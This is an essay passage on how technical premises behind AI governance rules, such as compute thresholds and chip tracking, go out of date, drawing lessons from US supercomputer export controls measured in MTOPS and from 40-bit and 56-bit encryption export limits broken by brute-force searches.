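# How technical assumptions in AI governance research go out of date

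## What a technical premise is, and which ones early AI governance relied on

AI governance covers the laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field propose such rules and study whether they work. Their proposals depend partly on values, such as how much risk a society should accept, and partly on facts about the technology, such as what a powerful system costs to build, who can pay for it, what a test can reveal and where the chips come from.

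A technical premise is a claim about how a technology works, or what it costs, that a policy argument depends on. Such a claim can be true when a researcher writes it down and false a few years later, while the policy based on it stays in force. AI governance is exposed to this problem because researchers wrote down many of its premises between 2020 and 2023, when one way of building AI dominated, and engineering practice has changed since.

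### One argument and its premises

In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked which AI models a government should regulate if it worries about severe risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons. One option they described was a compute threshold, under which legal duties would apply to any broadly capable model whose training compute exceeded a set amount. Training compute is all the computation used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Their example threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP.

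Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take roughly 10,000 such chips a full year. FLOP measures a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

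The argument for compute thresholds starts from the premises that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model and that a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous. Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will need. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, so only a few rich companies will attempt one. A government should therefore place duties on the developers of models above that threshold, before those models are trained if necessary, and leave everyone else alone.

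Different parts of that conclusion depend on different premises. If compute did not predict capability, the rule would still be cheap to run and would still fall on companies that can afford lawyers, but it would no longer identify the dangerous models. If compute did predict capability but a dangerous model became cheap to train, a well-placed threshold would still sort models correctly, but the regime would no longer be light because regulators would have more than a handful of companies to watch. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that if millions of actors could build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against misuse.

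If a model gains much of its ability after the training run, the figure a developer reports in advance describes a less capable system than the one people end up using, and the case for acting early is much weaker.

### From training run to everyday use

Whether these premises hold depends on the stage at which a model gains its abilities and incurs its costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean data, mostly text from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which has historically been the largest stage. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of text. Each time the model errs, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands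 of specialised chips.

The idea that compute predicts capability comes from pre-training. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and weights in the right proportions, a pattern described by "scaling laws". But skill at practical tasks improves less smoothly as prediction error falls, and some skills seem to appear suddenly.

In post-training, developers refine the pre-trained model. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. They may also use distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains abilities someone else paid to develop. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and recommended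 counting pre-training alone. The EU's AI Act counts the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, so "training compute" has had two meanings in the same debate.

Before release, developers usually surround the model with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions or other models to work with. The same weights can do more inside a better scaffold. The developer then chooses whether to release the model as closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers reach it through an interface. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back once they are released.

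Use is the last stage and the longest. Engineers call each run of a finished model "inference", and the computation it takes "inference compute". One request needs far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers so many requests that the total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Reasoning models use more compute per request because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers also keep updating the product, and users find new ways to get more out of it.

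### The common premises of 2020 to 2023

Five premises recur in the governance writing of these years. The most important is that a model's capability rises with the compute used to train it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo argued that nearly every major frontier AI regulation in force or in draft by early 2025 relied on this premise, both to decide which models a law covers and to justify controls on chip exports.

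A second premise is that training is the main cost and that this cost keeps most actors out. Anderljung and colleagues contrasted the tens of millions of dollars needed to create a leading model with the far lower cost of running one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formalizes the cost barrier. It writes a model's performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Each year, a given level of performance therefore costs less, so more actors can reach it, and a given budget buys more performance.

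In this model, the biggest spenders find new capabilities first and others follow later, unless performance hits a ceiling that lets the others catch up. The barrier to any particular capability is temporary, though one always remains at the leading edge. Much policy depends on the delay before others follow, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare for a dangerous capability to spread.

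Views about open-weight models followed from the same economics. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the compute cost of a new foundation model at $10–100 million and expected it to reach $1–10 billion. They concluded that advances at the frontier would come almost exclusively from leading labs. Their main worry was what would happen if a leading lab published its own weights, and they did not forecast a fixed gap between open and closed models. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey of open models, reported the prevailing view that open models trailed closed ones, though it also listed areas where some had caught up with ChatGPT. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) later noted that no open model had come close to the frontier when Seger and colleagues wrote.

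In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to a summary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), they promised internal and external security testing of models more powerful than the existing frontier "before their release". A commitment of this form assumes that a model's risks are settled at release. Many researchers disagreed even then. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment on deployed models at intervals such as every three months.

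The remaining premise is physical. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for verifying that nobody trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would sample chips and check records of what those chips had computed. This would require a directory of who owns every relevant chip, which looked feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make them. Shavit was unusually open about the scheme's limits, acknowledging that it would be useful only while the most advanced models still required large-scale training on specialised chips, and that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might be impossible to locate.

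| Premise | Representative text | What rested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tracks training compute | Anderljung and colleagues | Compute thresholds |
| Training is the main cost and keeps most actors out | Pilz and colleagues | Oversight of a few large developers |
| Open-weight models stay well behind | Seger and colleagues | A focus on what leading labs release |
| One assessment, before release, is enough | White House commitments, in CNAS | Pre-release testing |
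| The chips needed are scarce and traceable | Shavit | Chip registries and inspections |

The premises depend on each other. If training becomes cheaper, so that it needs fewer chips, tracking chips reveals less. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones, pre-release testing at a few closed labs covers a smaller share of the danger.

### Three ways a premise fails

The mildest failure is drift, in which the relationship a premise describes still holds but its numerical value changes. Pilz and colleagues describe how algorithmic efficiency (fₐ) and hardware price performance (fₕ) keep rising, so a fixed amount of money or compute yields more performance over time. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at the same accuracy. A regulator can respond to drift by changing the number, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it.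 Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, since smaller runs become more capable, but also a reason to raise it if it starts to cover small developers or if the models above it prove harmless.

A worse failure occurs when a proxy stops tracking what it stands for. A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what it is meant to address. Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a further step removed. If developers found a way to improve models with little additional training compute, a regulator could still measure training compute exactly. But moving the threshold up or down would not make it track capability any better, so the regulator would need a different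 measure.

Other premises fail because they rely on categories that reflect how engineers built at the time and no longer match anything. Caputo's example is the word "model" in the EU's AI Act, which was a reasonable choice when legislators drafted the law. It fits less well if the risk comes from a system in which several models, tools and a scaffold act together, and no single set of weights accounts for what the whole can do. In that case the definition has to change, because no threshold can be right for a system that the definition doesn't cover.

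These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Gradual drift can hide the fact that a proxy no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, because each updated number seems to fix the rule for a while. A researcher can distinguish the cases by asking whether the rule needs a new value, a new measurement or a new definition.

### From paper to law

A premise usually enters law as a number or a defined term, and it tends to lose its qualifications in the process. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ FLOP in an appendix, as an example, and said they had no definite recommendation. They also warned that the figure would capture less of the danger as algorithms improved, and suggested a formula to lower it over time, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.

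Three months later a US executive order, since revoked, attached reporting duties to the same figure, and in 2024 the EU adopted a threshold of 10²⁵. The drafters of the US order may not have taken their figure from the white paper. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10²⁶ as having "emerged as a standard" and cited papers from 2023 and 2024 for the general approach. It also predicted that the threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems, whereas the 2023 proposal would have lowered it.

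Heim and Koessler remarked in 2024 that only a few papers discussed compute thresholds, although governments on two continents had already adopted them.

Once a premise is in a legal text, it is slow to change. A legislature has to draft, negotiate and vote, and an agency usually has to consult, while a company can change its training methods from one model to the next without asking anyone. Vaguer wording would stay accurate for longer, but companies need to know whether a rule applies to them, and Caputo accepts that rules need specifics to mean anything.

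Some laws therefore allow officials to update them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to keep the criteria for the Act's most demanding duties in line with the technology. This works best for drift, because officials can replace one number with another. It can also help with a failing proxy if the Commission finds a better measure. A term like "model" is harder to change because it is used throughout the Act and other provisions depend on it.

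## Supercomputer export controls based on processing speed, 1990s to 2006

From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a single measure of speed to decide which computers its companies could sell freely abroad. Officials expressed a technical assumption as a number, Congress wrote the unit of measurement into law, and government auditors recorded what happened as the hardware changed.

The United States controlled these exports to keep potential adversaries from using American computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. A company needed a government licence to ship a computer faster than the limit to a country such as China or Russia, but not to ship a slower one. The policy was based on the assumption that militarily useful computing requires an unusually fast machine, and that such machines are rare enough to track.

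*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes a Cold War market with only a few supercomputers, almost all of them American. Japanese firms became serious competitors in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that for seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

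### What the unit measured

MTOPS is the unit of composite theoretical performance, a score that a manufacturer could calculate from a machine's design without running any software. The formula took the rate at which each computing element could carry out operations, adjusted it for word length (the number of bits an element handles at once), and gave a little weight to how fast data moved inside the machine. Its designers wanted a simple measure that would apply to many kinds of hardware and any intended use.

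The score was theoretical because real processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the controls several times and found in *Export Controls* (2000) that the score depended heavily, if not exclusively, on clock rate. It left out memory retrieval times, the speed of a machine's internal connections and the way its processors exchanged results.

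In December 1997, the Defense Department brought together experts to examine the MTOPS measure. They found that delivered performance could differ from the rated figure by a factor of two, but still thought MTOPS was good enough for a single computing element. By 2000, specialists in government and industry told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid.

### The Stanford study and its test of control

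Early in 1993, an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics challenged the newly elected President Clinton to raise the limit, because her company was now building workstations that exceeded it. The administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994 and began another review a year later. For that review, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, which Stanford University published.

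Goodman and colleagues tried to derive a limit from the assumptions behind the policy. They set out three:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved properly without high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two is false, the policy has no purpose. If the third is false, nobody can carry it out.

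A workable limit has to be at least as high as the speed of the fastest machine that is either uncontrollable or already owned by a country of concern, because slower machines are already available. It also has to be no higher than the speed needed for the least demanding military applications that uncontrollable machines cannot run, because a higher limit would allow exports of machines that can run them. If uncontrollable machines can run every military application, no workable limit exists.

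To find the lowest workable threshold, Goodman and colleagues had to assess which machines could be controlled. They considered a machine's size, age and entry price, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. A supercomputer that needed liquid cooling and the maker's own technicians was easy to track. A Silicon Graphics server was harder to track because a customer could buy a basic version for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processor boards later without telling anyone. Goodman and colleagues judged that such servers could no longer be controlled about two years after they first shipped, when a second-hand market had formed.

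On this test the bottom of the range was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Goodman and colleagues expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The important military applications above the 1995 level began at around 7,000 MTOPS, with another group at around 10,000. A limit of up to 7,000 would therefore work, but not for long, and they advised the government to review it at least once a year.

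They also saw that the third premise would fail altogether if the industry moved from building powerful individual machines to making building blocks that customers could combine and whose export could not be controlled. The first premise was already weak, because a very large share of the military applications they examined, including the basic work of designing a nuclear weapon, ran on machines that could no longer be controlled.

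### The 1996 rules and the 1997 statute

In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence, and exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially forbidden. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and weapons programmes.

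The Stanford study had just concluded that nobody could control machines below 4,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that officials could neither explain nor document the choice of the lower figure, 2,000 MTOPS. The rule also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is hard to do in China without intelligence that only a government has. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, unlicensed machines reached China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

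In November 1997, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a licence. After delivery, officials also had to check that each machine was where it was supposed to be.

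The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting about six months. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, all militarily significant uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security.

Congress had thus written into law a speed threshold that was at most half of what the government's own study considered controllable, and a unit of measurement that officials could not easily replace. In January 2001 Clinton called for an end to the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed for them. But McLoughlin and Fergusson report that he kept them because the statute required it.

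### How fast the limit rose

The licence limit for tier 3 countries rose five times in the six years after January 1996. The dates below are the announcement dates given by GAO and by McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Announced | Highest speed without a licence (MTOPS) | Increase in the civilian limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | 1.8 times |
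| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in 72 months, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling about every 15 months on average. The limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to the same level, doubling every 11 months on average. But the civilian limit doubled only about every 27 months until August 2000, and about every six months after that.

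The limit rose about twice as fast as the speed of ordinary processors. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, and most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The top of the range tripled in roughly four years, which is a doubling every two and a half years.

The administration set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS to allow exports of an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS, and the limit of 190,000 MTOPS to allow exports of a 32-processor server. The server was about seven times as fast as the first machine, mostly because it had four times as many processors. Each processor was less than twice as fast.

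The statutory delay made it harder for the controls to keep up with processing speeds. The notification level announced in July 1999 came into force in February 2000, just as the administration announced the next one. That one took effect on 14 August 2000, and sixteen days later the President proposed another. By the time the 28,000 notification level applied, in late February 2001, the licence limit had already risen to 85,000.

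### Mass-market chips and clusters

The first of two developments behind these changes was that ordinary commercial products reached the speed limit. By 2000, officials were setting the limit by asking manufacturers how fast the products they would be selling in large volumes within six months would be, then choosing a slightly higher figure. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of these chips and systems each month, too many to track. Under the 1996 rules, a typical new desktop in 2004 would have needed a licence for export to a Chinese military laboratory, and the fastest would have needed one for export to a Chinese bank.

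This looks like drift, and raising the limit was a reasonable response to it. But a higher limit could not fix the second development, clustering. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a problem among them. Each computer can be well below the limit while the group exceeds it. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. That was two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and much of the software was free. One Indian facility on the US government's list of risky buyers was advertising clusters of workstations.

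Goodman and colleagues had explained the limits of clusters in 1995. Compared with the connections inside a purpose-built supercomputer, the network between workstations carried data at a rate 10 to 100 times lower and took 10 to 100 times longer to deliver each message. Clusters therefore did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing a large batch of images, but badly on problems like weather prediction, where every piece constantly needed results from its neighbours. They were also harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

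The figure of 70,000 may be inaccurate for the same reason. GAO warned that nobody can rate a cluster accurately by multiplying the MTOPS of one computer by the number of computers, because this ignores the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Clustering therefore undermined the rule both because buyers could build clusters from computers that no longer needed licences and because MTOPS could not accurately measure the performance of those clusters.

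A better way of measuring individual machines would not have helped much. The advisory committee considered counting processors, measuring power dissipation and using a standard benchmark program, but none of these dealt with clusters. Restricting the networking equipment used in clusters also looked impractical, because factories around the world made it cheaply.

### The dispute between GAO and the executive branch

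GAO criticized every stage of this process, though its objections varied. In 1998 it doubted that control had failed, arguing that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The study also never calculated what control would cost, and its estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. In a second report published the same day, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated overseas sales and had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors. China's own machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000.

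The Commerce Department told GAO that whether a foreign company sells an equivalent product was the wrong test, a "Cold War concept" that made little sense when markets were global and borders porous. It added that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. But when GAO asked for the research showing that computing power was secondary for many military uses, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. Commerce did have the stronger argument about control, since the parts for a cluster could be American and still be impossible to track. Two years later GAO itself called the export control system ineffective because of clustering.

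GAO's longer-lasting complaint was that nobody had worked out what the limit was supposed to prevent. The Stanford researchers had agreed to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but could not get the data from the government. A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), returned to the three premises, again without the data, but it identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. When the President raised the limit to that level in August 2000, his report to Congress mentioned 22 applications, by GAO's count, and did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

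The increase to 190,000 went wrong in a different way, because it relied on a prediction that overestimated what the market would offer. The President's report predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found only one that made such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit, and Commerce had not checked it independently. Officials who have seen a limit fall behind the market several times may be too ready to believe that it is about to happen again.

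GAO also learned that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. To the auditors, this showed how much militarily useful computing power the new limit might release for export. The State Department accepted that the President's report had gaps but disagreed with the auditors, arguing that buyers could already do the vast majority of this work on uncontrolled machines, if a little more slowly. The American nuclear weapons laboratories were also moving to networks and clusters.

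Some defense officials believed that countries of concern could build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they still faced significant obstacles. An internal study from October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American vendors, and that the use of clusters abroad did not justify lifting export controls on every class of fast computer.

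The statute called for an assessment of the harm a faster computer could do, but the executive branch largely responded by identifying the computers whose export it could still stop. Defense officials told GAO that the market and their view of what was controllable had determined the figure of 190,000. That is a defensible way to choose a limit, but the limit does not show how dangerous faster computers are.

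### Weighted teraflops

The search for a new unit took several more years. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that MTOPS remained in use because the 1997 statute required it. In 2004 the department convened the panel of experts that GAO had recommended four years earlier, and the panel agreed on a formula called adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted the formula in December 2005. In February 2006 the President told Congress that adjusted peak performance would replace MTOPS, with a new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

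A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new formula counted only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientific simulation needs. It gave extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and are typical of specialized supercomputers. The administration argued that the formula was easier to calculate and separated special-order machines from commercial ones more accurately. But it still measured a theoretical peak, and the State Department had warned in 2002 that most experts thought a similar unit, adjusted gigaflops, had the same problems as MTOPS.

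GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the President's report had not fully met any of the statute's three requirements. The auditors could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels officials had considered. The evidence that such computers were widely available came partly from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on reports from their owners and makers. Commerce and Defense replied that they had compared the ranking with the government's own test data and found it consistent, but they did not document how many systems they had compared.

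The new unit also brought another large relaxation of the controls. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions. The President's report did not mention this.

The Department of Defense told GAO that military uses of computing were too numerous and changed too quickly for anyone to list and assess every one as the law required. GAO noted that the President's report did not include this explanation or indicate that the executive branch had asked Congress to change the requirement.

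## Encryption export controls based on key length

The United States limited exports of strong encryption while it was also limiting exports of fast computers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could sell mass-market programs abroad fairly freely if the keys were 40 bits long. Most stronger products stayed on the US Munitions List, and exporting them required the State Department's approval.

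The limit was based on the assumption that American intelligence agencies could break a 40-bit key and ordinary attackers could not. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, described it that way in a message quoted in the mailing-list exchange *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995). He had just broken exportable encryption himself, and he added that it was no longer secure against amateurs.

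The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the conditions for easy export. Programs had to prevent users from changing the encryption, and the public keys that two computers used to agree on a secret key could be no longer than 512 bits. The State Department set out these details in a newsletter, so it could change them without formal public comment. Officials had to review the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods periodically, but not the Munitions List.

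### Brute-force search

If a cipher has no mathematical shortcut, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable, which is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the work.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, uses 56-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, or 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998) reports that an ordinary 200 MHz Pentium computer could test about a million DES keys per second. At that speed, one computer would take about six days on average to find a 40-bit key and more than 1,100 years to find a 56-bit key.

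An attacker can shorten the search by adding machines, because each can work through its own share of the keys independently. Clusters of ordinary computers were therefore ideal for breaking codes, even though they handled problems like weather prediction poorly. Longer keys add almost no work for users, because encrypting with 128-bit keys typically takes little more computing than encrypting with 40-bit keys (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, 1996).

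As a rule of thumb, computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, each added bit keeps a key safe for another 18 months against an attacker with a fixed budget. The 16 bits between the export limit and DES therefore added about 24 years of protection.

### The public demonstrations

In July 1995 Hal Finney posted a recorded Netscape browser session, encrypted with the 40-bit export version of the RC4 cipher, and challenged readers of a mailing list to break it. Two independent efforts succeeded at almost the same time in August. One of them, by Doligez, took eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations.

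Netscape replied that breaking the key had taken $10,000 worth of computing, so 40-bit keys could safely protect anything worth less. Goldberg and Wagner disagreed in *Architectural considerations for cryptanalytic hardware* (1996), because students and employees at many organizations could use idle machines for free. Another reader of the mailing list objected to Doligez that there were hundreds of cheaper ways to steal a credit card number. That was fair for card numbers, but people also used the same encryption for information that a thief could not get from a shop's receipts.

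In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths, to show that customers needed longer keys. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit message on the day the contest opened. He used about 250 idle machines and needed just under three and a half hours (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*).

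The DES message took longer. Rocke Verser, a programmer in Colorado, wrote software that volunteers could run on their own computers. A central server gave them blocks of keys to test and recorded which blocks they had finished. Verser (1997), in *DESCHALL Press Release*, counted about 78,000 participating internet addresses, with a peak of 14,000 in one day. An ordinary Pentium with 16 megabytes of memory found the key in June, after the volunteers had searched almost a quarter of the possible keys. It was the first time anyone had publicly broken a DES message by brute force.

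A volunteer search on this scale was a poor model of a real attack, because nobody could keep it secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, answered that objection in July 1998 with a machine built only to search for DES keys. It was a personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus, it had more than 37,000 parallel search units, and most of its budget of under $250,000 went to research and design. It found the key to a new RSA challenge in 56 hours.

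In January 1999, the same machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999). The table adds two other searches and shows the share of possible keys each team tried. Its figures come mostly from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* (2001), and the share for January 1997 is calculated from the speed Goldberg reported.

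| Solved | Key | Machines | Time | Share of keys searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations | 8 days | Just over half |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RSA challenge | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 computers a day | 96 days, by EFF's count | 25% |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | Tens of thousands of computers | About 250 days | 47% |
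| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' computers | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours | 22% |

Some of these times depended heavily on luck. EFF's machine tested about 89 billion keys per second, so an average search would take it 4.7 days, roughly twice as long as it took in the contest. Whether a key is long enough also depends on how long the secret has to last. The New York Times (1997) observed after the 250-day search that a 56-bit key would still protect a company's earnings figures for the day before their release, but not the formula for Coca-Cola.

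Doligez's workstations averaged 850,000 keys per second, and the 1999 search averaged 199 billion, about 234,000 times as many. That increase offsets almost 18 bits of key length. A small part of it comes from the change of cipher, since Goldberg and Wagner found that a personal computer tested DES keys about twice as fast as RC4 keys. The 18-month rule accounts for only a fivefold improvement over those three and a half years. Most of the rest came from people pooling computers and designing special chips.

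### The 1996 forecast

Blaze and colleagues calculated in January 1996 when short keys would stop being safe. The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser export rules, had paid for the seven cryptographers and computer scientists to meet. For each kind of attacker, they assumed a budget, then worked out how many chips it would buy and how long those chips would take to try every key.

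| Attack | Estimate in 1996 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit key, spare computer time | 1 week | 8 days in 1995; 3.5 hours in 1997 |
| 56-bit key, spare computer time | Infeasible | Volunteers succeeded in 1997 |
| 56-bit key, $300,000 of custom chips | 3 hours | EFF's machine, under $250,000: 4.7 days on average |
| 56-bit key, $10,000 of programmable chips, ten years later | Under a week | 8.7 days on average |

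The last result comes from *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA* (2006), in which Kumar, Paar and colleagues designed a machine with 120 cheap programmable chips and calculated its average search time. The ten-year forecast was therefore off by less than one bit.

The estimates for 1996 were less accurate. Blaze and colleagues thought that a $400 programmable chip could find a 40-bit RC4 key in five hours, for eight cents per key. Goldberg and Wagner showed that this was unrealistic. The chip would have to test 30 million keys per second, and preparing RC4 to test each key takes at least 1,024 sequential operations, so it would need to perform at least 30 billion operations per second. In their measurements, RC4 ran about twice as well on an ordinary computer as on programmable chips. Compared with EFF's machine, the estimate for custom chips was too optimistic by a factor of about 30, although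 EFF's budget included design work that the estimate left out.

These errors matter less than they seem to, because a factor of 30 corresponds to only five bits of key length. Clayton judged that the optimism about programmable chips changed the recommended length by only a couple of bits.

Blaze and colleagues' more serious mistake was to call it infeasible to search for a 56-bit key using spare computer time. They classified attackers by budget, and Verser's volunteers spent almost nothing. Curtin and Dolske concluded that people with no budget but with friends on the internet could now do what had once required a large organization.

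The same estimates can test the premise behind the export limit. Blaze and colleagues calculated that in late 1995 a user needed 45 bits for protection against a hacker with spare computer time, 55 against a small business with $10,000, 70 against a large company with $10 million, and 75 against an intelligence agency with $300 million. A 60-bit key would have met the government's requirements if "ordinary attackers" meant hackers and small businesses, but the 40-bit limit was too low to protect even against hackers.

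If ordinary attackers included large companies, the gap between them and an intelligence agency was much smaller, at only five bits of key length. At one bit every 18 months, a large company would take seven and a half years to gain five bits, so by about 2003 it could break a key that an agency could only just break in 1995. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

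### The government's case for the limits

The National Research Council studied the controls for Congress and found that they served mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to give the government a way to monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to read foreign communications, but they wanted to postpone the loss.

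Public demonstrations that an amateur could read one message in eight days did little to weaken that argument, because they did not stop an agency from reading millions. According to figures from Blaze and colleagues, a $300 million machine could find a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds and a 56-bit DES key in 12 seconds. In a day, it could recover more than 400 million 40-bit keys but only about 7,200 DES keys. This gives an agency that collects communications in bulk a strong reason to prefer the lower limit.

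The demonstrations discredited the idea that the limit left customers adequately protected. They also undermined officials' claims about DES. According to EFF, officials had said that governments could not decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. Officials used this claim to argue for key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain.

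### How the limits loosened, 1996 to 2000

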